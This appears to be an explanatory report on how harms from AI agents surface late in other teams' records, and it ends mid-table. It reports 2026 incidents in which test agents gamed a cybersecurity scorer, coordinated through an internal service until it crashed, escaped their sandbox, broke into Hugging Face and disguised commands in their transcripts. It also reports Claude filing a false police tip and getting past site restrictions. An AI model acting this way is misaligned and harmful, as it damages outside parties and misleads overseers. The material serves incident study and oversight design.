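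Even a complete incident log isn't enough to tell whether agents make failures more likely. Suppose AI-assisted changes contributed to 30 of a company's last 100 incidents, and other changes caused the remaining 70. If AI assisted with 20% of all changes, those changes caused incidents about 1.7 times as often as the others. If it assisted with 60%, they caused incidents less than a third as often. The company also has to record the agent's part in changes that caused no incidents, which the on-call engineers who keep the log may never see.

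## AI laboratory incidents first recorded by other teams and outside organizations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing brought down one of the company's internal services and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI accepts that its agents did both, so their role is less disputed than in Amazon's outages. Neither incident appeared first in the test results. OpenAI's incident responders dealt with the outage, and Hugging Face's security staff found the break-in.

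The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that an agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target system protects. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it wanted an accurate score rather than a high one. But the agents were trying to pass, and the scoring did not penalize them for damaging other people's computers.

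Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness that the agent had to use couldn't be exploited. Honest work on such a task always scores zero, so trying something else can't lower the agent's score. METR found that most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which an agent acting only to raise its own score would not have done.

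### The outage at OpenAI

The outage affected an internal copy of Artifactory, a service from which OpenAI's agents download software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for each other there in May. One note, on 12 May, asked other agents to upload a missing file if they had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board.

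On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, and late on 4 July the service went down under the load.

An alert on 5 July brought in OpenAI's incident responders, who opened a security incident while restoring the service. They found an unauthorised user account and unauthorised software, so the first cause OpenAI gives is that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. This didn't identify who had done it. OpenAI's account doesn't give a date for when the responders blamed the agents, but they revoked the agents' credentials later on 5 July, which suggests that they had made the connection by then.

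A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, a little over a day after the failure. Until then, any research that needed a package from the service would have had to wait. OpenAI says the agents' activity did not affect its products or customers' data, so a manager who monitored only the products would have seen nothing unusual.

Responders had seen the message board eight days before the alert, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI reported the weakness in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

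### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent the first two days mostly on preparation, which included taking over a program that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They were inside Hugging Face's own systems from 11 to 13 July. A legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts that period at roughly two and a half days.

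Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate serious security warnings from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says this happened earlier that week, so detection took at most about five days. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

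Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. The log showed what the agents had done but not whose they were, and Hugging Face said it didn't know which model they used. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose restrictions somebody had bypassed, or an unrestricted one that anyone can download. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

By then Hugging Face's staff had already worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced stolen credentials, and the company had brought in outside forensic specialists. It also had to find out which customers to warn. According to Xinhua, the company's later investigation found that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets.

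### How OpenAI made the connection

The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attackers had reached its data. It did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about a different problem. Agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI linked this to an ExploitGym run but still had no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face login credentials in files that agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service.

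The two companies therefore traced the attack by comparing their records, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. If the agents' requests had identified their owner, Hugging Face might have known whom to contact on the first day. OpenAI says the actions behind the 19 July alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it was partly luck that OpenAI was investigating its agents that weekend.

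OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July but did not make clear when it had discovered it. Reuters reported that the company made the connection only after Hugging Face's disclosure, and Forlini noted on 29 July that the exact date was still unknown. OpenAI's technical report later supported Reuters' order of events and dated the discovery to 20 July.

The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI should have known sooner. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert is the most awkward for the company, because its staff correctly identified the source two weeks before the break-in. Stopping the run that day would probably have prevented the outage, but it might not have protected Hugging Face. Even after OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the service in early July, the agents got out again within days of the tests resuming.

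An intervention in May might have made more difference. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had access to the first message board and, unintentionally, to the internet. Its agents may have learned during that training that looking for other agents was worthwhile.

OpenAI has since deployed software that monitors agents' written reasoning, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI made this judgement already knowing the details of the attack. People also received the June alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

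### What METR found in the agents' records

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure described a swarm of short-lived computing environments but did not include the number of agents.

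Hugging Face also had an incomplete view of the agents' motive. Its investigation indicated that they wanted the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, and reject a flag obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flags would have passed. If so, the search that harmed Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

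The same belief led agents to look for ways to falsify their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised one command as another, though always on a small scale. Transcripts are usually the deploying team's best evidence of what an agent did, but records from a receiving team such as Hugging Face can provide a separate check.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. It relied heavily on AI agents to read them and says these agents were often unreliable. It did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed the outage and linked their agents to Hugging Face come from OpenAI.

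### A later cost in the legal department

On 16 November, four months after the agents had finished, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The lawsuit added a cost to a separate set of accounts. OpenAI's lawyers had work to do well before then, because the state had opened an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena at the end of that month.

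The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

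California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it operates. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times during tests, and that the company admitted this to investigators. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each customer it found OpenAI had misled.

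The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is correct, OpenAI had records of more than 50 others that it had not made public. Losing control of an agent doesn't always harm anyone else, so this figure is not a count of people harmed.

Some of the harm eventually fell on the researchers themselves. OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. A team that looked only at its test scores would have had no warning that it was about to lose access to both.

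### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew something was wrong before the agents' owner did. In an incident involving Anthropic and the Philadelphia police, the owner knew first.

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police collect information about homicides. The model filled in the form for a real case but left the name and contact fields blank. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes it as writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Filling in a form is a reasonable example task for a webpage, so a measure of completed tasks could have counted this as a success.

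The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam label kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also left nobody with a reason to look at it again, so the police would probably never have traced it to an AI model on their own.

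Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. TechCrunch reported that the company discovered it more than two months after the model sent it, as Mitchell notes in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If so, Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after finding out.

Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police were angry and complained that Anthropic took months to inform them. The department said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

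The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four categories. Claude submitted sensitive forms, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

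Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The police's account supports this for the tip, which no detective spent time on before October. The other cases are harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some losses might also go unrecorded, such as the fee a data owner misses when an agent reaches the data without paying.

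Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### Break-ins that the victims missed

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had gained access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Two of the companies hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet.

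Anthropic found these cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the earlier search. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, for Claude to review. The review identified the same four incidents as serious and no others. This is reassuring, although Claude would not have reviewed any relevant transcript that the first scan missed.

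### The incidents side by side

In the table, time to attribution runs from the start of the outage, the first break-in or the submission of the tip until somebody identified the agents as the source.

| Incident | Agent's goal | First ledger | First observer | Time to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at OpenAI, 4 July | Pass a cybersecurity test | OpenAI's monitoring alerts and incident log | OpenAI's incident responders | Apparently about a day |
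| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Pass the same test | Hugging Face's security alerts | Hugging Face's security staff | 9 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Make up and carry out tasks on webpages | The police website's tip records, as spam | Anthropic | More than two months |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in, January | Pass a cybersecurity test | Probably Anthropic's test transcripts | Anthropic, as far as its report shows | About seven months |

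Attribution was fastest when the agents and the damaged service belonged to the same company. OpenAI's responders could examine both the service and the agents' credentials on the same day, whereas Hugging Face had only the evidence from its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face was also large and disruptive enough to set off alarms, while a single false tip looked like ordinary spam. The time in the first row would be longer if counted from 26 June, when the agents took control of Artifactory, because OpenAI's responders did not discover that until 5 July.

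These times are probably shorter than is typical for harms of this kind, because the table can include only incidents that someone eventually traced. If Anthropic had never searched its transcripts, and one of the two companies that missed a break-in had later found the damage and blamed an ordinary hacker, the incident would have no time to attribution.

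## Why warnings are slow to reach the agent's owner

When an AI agent adds to a warehouse's overtime, the warehouse manager may know about the overspend for weeks before anyone connects it with the agent. Detection latency, the delay in tracing a harm to its source, consists of several waits, and better data shortens only some of them.

| Stage | What sets its length |
|---|---|
| The cost occurs | How long the agent's action takes to have an effect, from minutes for a repeat call to months for a lost customer |
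| Someone records it | How often the receiving team updates its ledger, and whether it counts that kind of cost at all |
| Someone notices that it is unusual | How large the cost is beside the ledger's ordinary ups and downs, and whether anyone reads the ledger |
| Someone reports it outside the team | Whether the team already has an explanation, and whether any rule requires a report |
| Someone links it to the agent | Whether the records identify the agent, and whether one person can see both teams' records |
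| Someone acts on it | Who has authority over the agent, and what they would lose by changing it |

Detection ends at the fifth stage, but the harm keeps growing until the sixth. The stages can come in a different order. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff traced a suspicious network scan to the company's agents a week before those agents brought down an internal service.

### What a monthly close adds

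Suppose a firm adds up each team's costs once a month, and its accountants take eight days to close the books. A cost incurred on the first day of a 30-day month appears in a report about 38 days later, and one incurred on the last day appears about eight days later. If costs arise evenly through the month, the average delay is half a month plus the closing time, or 15 + 8 = 23 days. A weekly report that takes one day to prepare would cut the average to four and a half days.

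The first monthly report may also be hard to interpret. Suppose the retailer's sales agent starts promising next-day delivery in the middle of a month, which costs the warehouse $3,600 a week in overtime. The report that arrives 23 days later covers only half a month of this and shows about $7,700 of extra overtime, which looks like a busy fortnight. The first report on a full month arrives after 53 days, by which time the firm has spent about $27,000 on the extra overtime.

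Even then, the warehouse manager may not have to explain anything, and faster accounts wouldn't change that. If the warehouse has a budget of $200,000 a month and head office asks only about overspends of more than 10%, the extra $15,400 falls below the limit. If head office then bases next year's budget on this year's spending, the overtime will no longer count as an overspend.

### Why information stays inside a team

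People often blame such delays on silos, meaning teams that share too little information with each other. Werhane (2022) quotes two dictionaries that describe a silo mentality as an unwillingness to share, but says it isn't an attitude or a deliberate mindset. Disciplining managers who hide problems won't help if everyone is honest and information still doesn't get from one team to another.

Warnings can be slow even between honest teams, and one reason is that teams use different terms. The warehouse records wages and the sales team records next-day orders, so a search for either term misses the other team's records.

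Separate data systems also hide an agent's total effect unless somebody adds the teams' figures together. Suppose an agent adds $2,000 a week to the costs of each of five teams, and each team's weekly costs normally vary with a standard deviation of $1,500. Each team sees a rise of 1.3 standard deviations, and chance alone produces one at least that large about every 11 weeks. If the five teams' costs vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of about $3,350, so the combined rise of $10,000 is about three standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise that large only about once in 700 weeks.

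A team may stop looking for the cause of a problem once it has a plausible local explanation. A warehouse manager who blames the overtime on a busy season has no reason to phone the sales team, and the explanation may be partly right. Zureich's experiment suggests that people also tend to overlook factors they aren't responsible for. A team that stays within its budget usually has no duty to report a cost to anyone.

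A detailed study of how these obstacles combine examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how Vaughan reconstructed almost a decade of decisions about the boosters at NASA, the US space agency, using sources that included an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with engineers and managers.

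Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, starting with the second. In a 2006 chapter of a NASA book on spaceflight history, Vaughan describes how engineers examined the damage, judged that it was within a safety margin, and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one. Senior managers depended on the same engineers for information, so they heard that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight.

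NASA had an open, deliberately adversarial four-level review before each launch. The reviewers still approved the flights because they relied on the engineers' diagnosis. Several levels of review for an AI agent would have the same weakness if reviewers at every level saw only the deploying team's summary.

Vaughan found that the actions she examined had followed NASA's rules, although she had expected misconduct because a presidential commission had reported that managers broke them. The commission's division of labour had helped to mislead it. With only three months, it relied on investigators to conduct interviews and brief the commissioners, and information lost its context along the way. Of the fifteen working engineers who had joined a teleconference about the launch the night before, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify. The participants had been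 at three sites, and until they read Vaughan's draft they knew only what had happened at their own site and what others had said on the line.

Vaughan's study gives detailed evidence about one agency, but it doesn't measure how many days a silo adds to detection. She found much the same pattern in the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, though that was also at NASA. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the Challenger launch, objected to her explanation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because people inside a silo can still choose to speak up, and their superiors can choose whether to listen.

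### Wells Fargo's sales figures

At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, some people did speak up. Its Community Bank division, which ran the branches, ranked employees by how many products they sold and kept raising sales goals until 2013. Some employees met their goals by opening accounts customers hadn't asked for, or by moving customers' money between accounts so that new ones looked used.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with a law firm, describes in detail who knew what. Many of the bankers said they had cheated because of pressure from managers, which an AI agent wouldn't feel. But the records were split up much as they are when an agent's harms appear in another team's metrics, with good sales figures in one division and evidence of harm in several other departments.

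| Who held the figures | What they could see | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Community Bank's leaders | Sales against goals, and the share of new accounts into which customers put money, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 | A tolerable by-product of selling |
| Internal investigators | Allegations of sales misconduct, which rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 | A worrying trend |
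| Human resources | Dismissals, staff turnover and complaints | Separate cases, with no system for combining them |
| Lawyers | Lawsuits by dismissed employees | A small part of the bank's employment litigation |
| Auditors | Checks for catching misconduct, and reports of rising allegations | Evidence that the checks worked |
| Board's audit committee | Sales misconduct listed among other kinds of employee fraud | A matter with little effect on customers |

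Wells Fargo grew during this period, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. The bank's main sales measure, roughly the number of products per customer, barely reflected this. It stood at 6.16 at the end of 2013. Consultants later removed every unfunded or suspect account they could identify from May 2011 to July 2015, which lowered the measure by no more than 0.04 in any quarter.

The bank's varied terms also obscured the pattern. Investigators counted "sales integrity" violations, while the Community Bank's leaders spoke of "slippage", which covered products that customers cancelled, never used or didn't need. Reports of suspicious activity listed the same misconduct under "False Statement". Lawyers and personnel managers often called it "gaming" and saw it as cheating the bonus scheme. The bank didn't recognise until a lawsuit in May 2015 that moving customers' money between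 accounts could also cost those customers fees.

Much earlier, in August 2004, a manager in internal investigations had reported that annual cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several people in the Community Bank, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher. A memo to senior executives that December omitted the report's content.

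Later figures reached senior people but had little effect. In February 2013 the head of investigations sent the personnel director, Hope Hardison, a table showing 935 dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012. She didn't recall reading it closely. Fourteen months later, she and the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, were alarmed to hear at a meeting that about 1,000 people had been dismissed in 2013. Another senior risk officer already knew that about 1,000 people lost their jobs this way each year, but considered the number low for such a large division.

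The chief executive, John Stumpf, also had the figure by late 2013. It was about 1% of the division's employees, and he took it as proof that the other 99% were behaving properly. This local explanation seemed sufficient, but the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and a new 1% lost their jobs each year.

The board was the last to learn the full numbers. Managers first listed sales practices as a notable risk in early 2014. In May 2015 the board's Risk Committee asked for the total number of dismissals but was given a figure of about 230, which came from a narrower investigation. The investigators counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. A committee of the board first received accurate annual totals in May 2016, almost 12 years after the investigator's warning. That September, the directors learned from a settlement with regulators that the bank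 had dismissed about 5,300 people since the start of 2011. The bank dropped its product sales goals on 1 October.

The directors blamed much of this delay on the bank's decentralised structure, which managers summed up as "run it like you own it". The Community Bank's risk officer and head of personnel reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt. Loughlin depended on them for information and couldn't order the division to change. The investigators were more independent, and the directors found no sign that the division pressed them to drop cases. So the bank was good at catching individual offenders, but nobody outside the division had both full information about the problem and the authority to change the goals.

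Structure was only part of the explanation. When a regional manager discussed sales pressure with Loughlin in 2012, Tolstedt told the manager to stop talking to him. A draft for the May 2015 committee meeting included the 1% figure, but the people preparing the draft removed it during a phone call. Emails suggest that the division's risk officer, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the figure was unreliable. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so the report doesn't include her explanation.

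The directors also had an interest in showing that managers had withheld information from them. According to a California State Assembly document, the four directors who oversaw the investigation included the chair of the board and the chair of its Risk Committee. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) describes the investigation as only nominally independent. The directors' report does criticise the board for moving too slowly, and its dismissal counts come from the bank's own databases, but its account of who misled whom deserves more caution.

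By the strict definition, Wells Fargo detected the problem in 2004, when its investigator connected the cheating with the sales goals, but the bank took another 12 years to act. Regional managers had also complained directly to the people who set the goals, who assumed the managers were bargaining for easier goals. A warning about an AI agent could stall in the same way if it goes only to the deploying team, because acting on it would require that team to give up some of its good results.

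### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A much faster failure cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in August 2012. The case is relevant only to delay, because the cause was a software fault and no system was pursuing a target at other people's expense. The main account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

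One of Knight's programs divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code on the program's eight servers missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had completed an order.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, another of Knight's systems started sending staff automated emails that named the order program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by 9:30, when the market opened and the fault began to do damage. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

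After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the problem at once, because they saw large positions building up in an account called the 33 Account. The account held several kinds of trade, including any that Knight's systems couldn't match with a customer's order, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. One part of the order system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the program that was sending new orders.

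The 33 Account had a $2 million limit. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, which together came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control that could stop the orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and that lagged when trading was heavy.

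Engineers then tried to fix the fault before they had found it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the system first would have stopped the losses while the engineers looked for the cause.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to look for this kind of weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't check whether its other systems could send faulty orders. The firm later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

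How long a firm can safely wait depends on how fast its systems can do damage. A 23-day average delay may be tolerable when the harm is $3,600 a week in overtime, but 45 minutes was ruinous for Knight. Most office agents are closer to the warehouse example, but an agent that can delete files or make payments could cause a large loss long before the month's accounts close. It makes sense to let staff pause such an agent before anyone has proved that it is responsible, although somebody else must then do its work or customers must wait.

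### The case for silos and quiet dashboards

Knight's unread emails also support the case for silos. People can read only so many warnings, and a team that deals with its own problems avoids interrupting everyone else. Specialists are also better at judging what is normal. A warehouse manager knows that overtime rises before a public holiday, but a sales manager looking at the same figures might mistake the rise for a problem.

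The more figures a firm monitors, the more false alarms it gets. Suppose 40 teams each share 25 weekly figures, and the firm investigates any figure more than two standard deviations from its average. If the figures follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces about 46 alarms a week. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to about three.

The higher threshold delays the alarm. The agent in the warehouse example adds $3,600 a week to overtime costs, which is 2.4 times their normal standard deviation of $1,500. The overtime would set off an alarm after about a week and a half on average with the lower threshold, and after a little over three and a half weeks with the higher one. The extra two weeks or so of overtime would cost about $7,500, which may well be less than the cost of investigating more than 40 extra false alarms every week. The higher threshold could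 therefore be the better choice for a harm this small.

Sharing a figure also doesn't guarantee that anybody will notice it. The chapter from NASA recounts that the presidential commission on Challenger found NASA's list of critical items so long that each problem seemed less serious. Most of the quarterly reports to Wells Fargo's audit committee mentioned allegations about sales practices, but the reports ran 50 to 150 pages, and the directors didn't see how important the allegations were.

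Wells Fargo's managers believed that decentralisation put decisions closer to customers and had helped the bank come through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unscathed. They may have been right about the crisis, although the bank's survival doesn't show that a more centralised bank would have done worse. The directors did not think a decentralised structure was necessarily harmful.

How large a problem looks depends partly on who chooses the threshold for counting it. The Risk Committee heard about only 230 dismissals in 2015, partly because the Community Bank had looked for employees who had falsified at least 50 customers' phone numbers in three months. Such a high threshold protects employees from accusations over honest mistakes, but it also makes the problem look smaller, which benefited the division that chose it.

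The argument for silos is strongest when a team can fix its own problem. A warehouse manager can handle a busy week by changing the shifts, and nobody else needs to know. But if the warehouse is busy because an agent keeps promising next-day delivery, changing the shifts won't stop the promises, and the manager may keep changing them for months without learning that the agent exists.

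## How to monitor one agent across several teams' metrics

A firm can shorten these delays by deciding, before it launches an agent, which other teams' figures to watch and who must act when one of them changes. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every team that handles what the agent produces.
2. Choose a few measures from those teams' ledgers that the agent must not worsen.
3. Record how those measures behave before the launch.
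4. Set a rule for when a change is large enough to raise an alarm.
5. Name the people who receive the alarm, and decide what they can do about it.

For the first step, someone can follow a few dozen finished requests and note every team that deals with them afterwards. For the invented support agent, this would identify the phone, finance and complaints teams. The agent's permissions are also worth checking, because the owners of the systems it can write to may have nothing to do with customers' requests. For example, OpenAI's agents brought down a package service, and a list based only on their test results would have left out the people who ran it.

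Each team on the list can then say which of its figures would get worse if the agent did its job badly.

### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

Internet companies already do something similar when they change their websites and apps. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the change and the rest don't, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the change. Companies track the metric they hope to improve, along with guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen.

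Airbnb built its guardrail system to catch changes that improve one team's metrics but harm another's, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). The system flags an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold t. It also requires a reasonably precise estimate, for example a standard error below 0.8t. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, it can flag any statistically significant fall, however small.

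A limit of 0.8t is fairly loose. At the largest error it allows, a harmless change has about an 11% chance of appearing to exceed the threshold, and a change that does twice the threshold's harm has about an 11% chance of being missed. A stricter limit would reduce both risks but require longer experiments. When the system flags an experiment, the affected teams review it. Airbnb flagged about 25 experiments a month and stopped about five, so most went ahead after review.

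*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains Spotify's more formal rule. Spotify recommends a change only if it improves at least one success metric, passes every guardrail, shows no evidence of harm on any metric, and was tested in an experiment that ran properly.

When the data are inconclusive, a change passes an ordinary test for harm but fails the guardrail test. Let δ be the change's effect on a metric, where a negative number is worse, and let M be the largest loss the company will accept. The ordinary test stops the change only if the data show that δ < 0, while the guardrail test lets it through only if the data show that δ > −M.

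Alibaba's experiment on Taobao found no significant rise in repeat contacts on standard requests, so the agent would have passed an ordinary significance test. But the data were also consistent with a rise of about five points, so the agent would have failed a guardrail that required ruling out a rise of more than one point. Failing wouldn't prove the agent harmful, but Alibaba would have needed more data before expanding it.

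Guardrails also make trials longer. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* points out that a harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has only a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of passing them all. Raising each chance to 98% brings the overall chance back to at least 80%, but requires more customers.

Suppose the support team tests its agent's quick closes on half of its 10,000 weekly requests. Normally 10% of customers phone afterwards, and the firm will accept a rise of one percentage point. The team allows a 5% risk of passing an agent that causes a one-point rise. To have an 80% chance of passing a harmless agent, it needs about 11,000 customers in each group, which takes just over two weeks. For a 98% chance, it needs about 25,000, which takes five weeks. With more guardrails, a harmless agent needs a higher chance of passing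 each one to pass them all, so it makes sense to choose a few carefully instead of adding every figure that somebody might care about.

Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists how often customers contact support as a common guardrail metric. It also describes how Spotify set the required guardrails for its whole mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025, to stop teams from leaving out inconvenient metrics. A firm could similarly let the phone team choose the phone metric and its margin, since the support team has a reason to prefer a generous margin.

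Spotify, which sells its testing platform to other companies, says it rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect harm. But according to the same page, that figure also includes experiments that simply failed to improve their success metric, so guardrails alone must account for less than 42%.

A trial of a few weeks misses slow harms such as lost customers, and the agent may behave differently after somebody changes its instructions or underlying model. The firm therefore has to keep monitoring after launch, when it may no longer have a comparison group.

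### Two alarm rules

Suppose the phone team normally gets 40,000 calls a week with a standard deviation of 2,000. The agent's quick closes add 2,000 calls, which is one standard deviation. If x(t) is the number of calls in week t, then

z(t) = (x(t) − 40,000) / 2,000

is the number of standard deviations above the average.

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold that raises an alarm when z(t) is above 3, which here means more than 46,000 calls. Its false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm in a week when nothing has changed. If weekly call counts are independent and normally distributed, this is 0.135%, or one false alarm every 741 weeks on average.

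The average time to detection is the expected number of weeks from the start of a lasting change to the alarm. With the agent's extra calls, the phone team gets an average of 42,000 calls a week, and the chance of exceeding the alarm threshold of 46,000 in any week is only 2.275%. The average time to detection is therefore 1/0.02275 ≈ 44 weeks, which matches the 43.96 in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*. There is also a one in ten chance that the team would wait more than 100 weeks.

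The threshold is slow because it treats each week separately. A week with 42,000 calls is ordinary, but ten such weeks in a row are not. Factories have long used a cumulative sum to catch small, lasting changes like this:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, S loses half a point in an average week when nothing has changed, but it can't fall below zero, so a quiet spring doesn't cancel out extra calls in the summer. After a rise of one standard deviation, S gains half a point in an average week and takes about ten weeks to reach h = 5. Ten invented weeks after the agent starts using quick closes might look like this:

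| Week | Calls | z | S |
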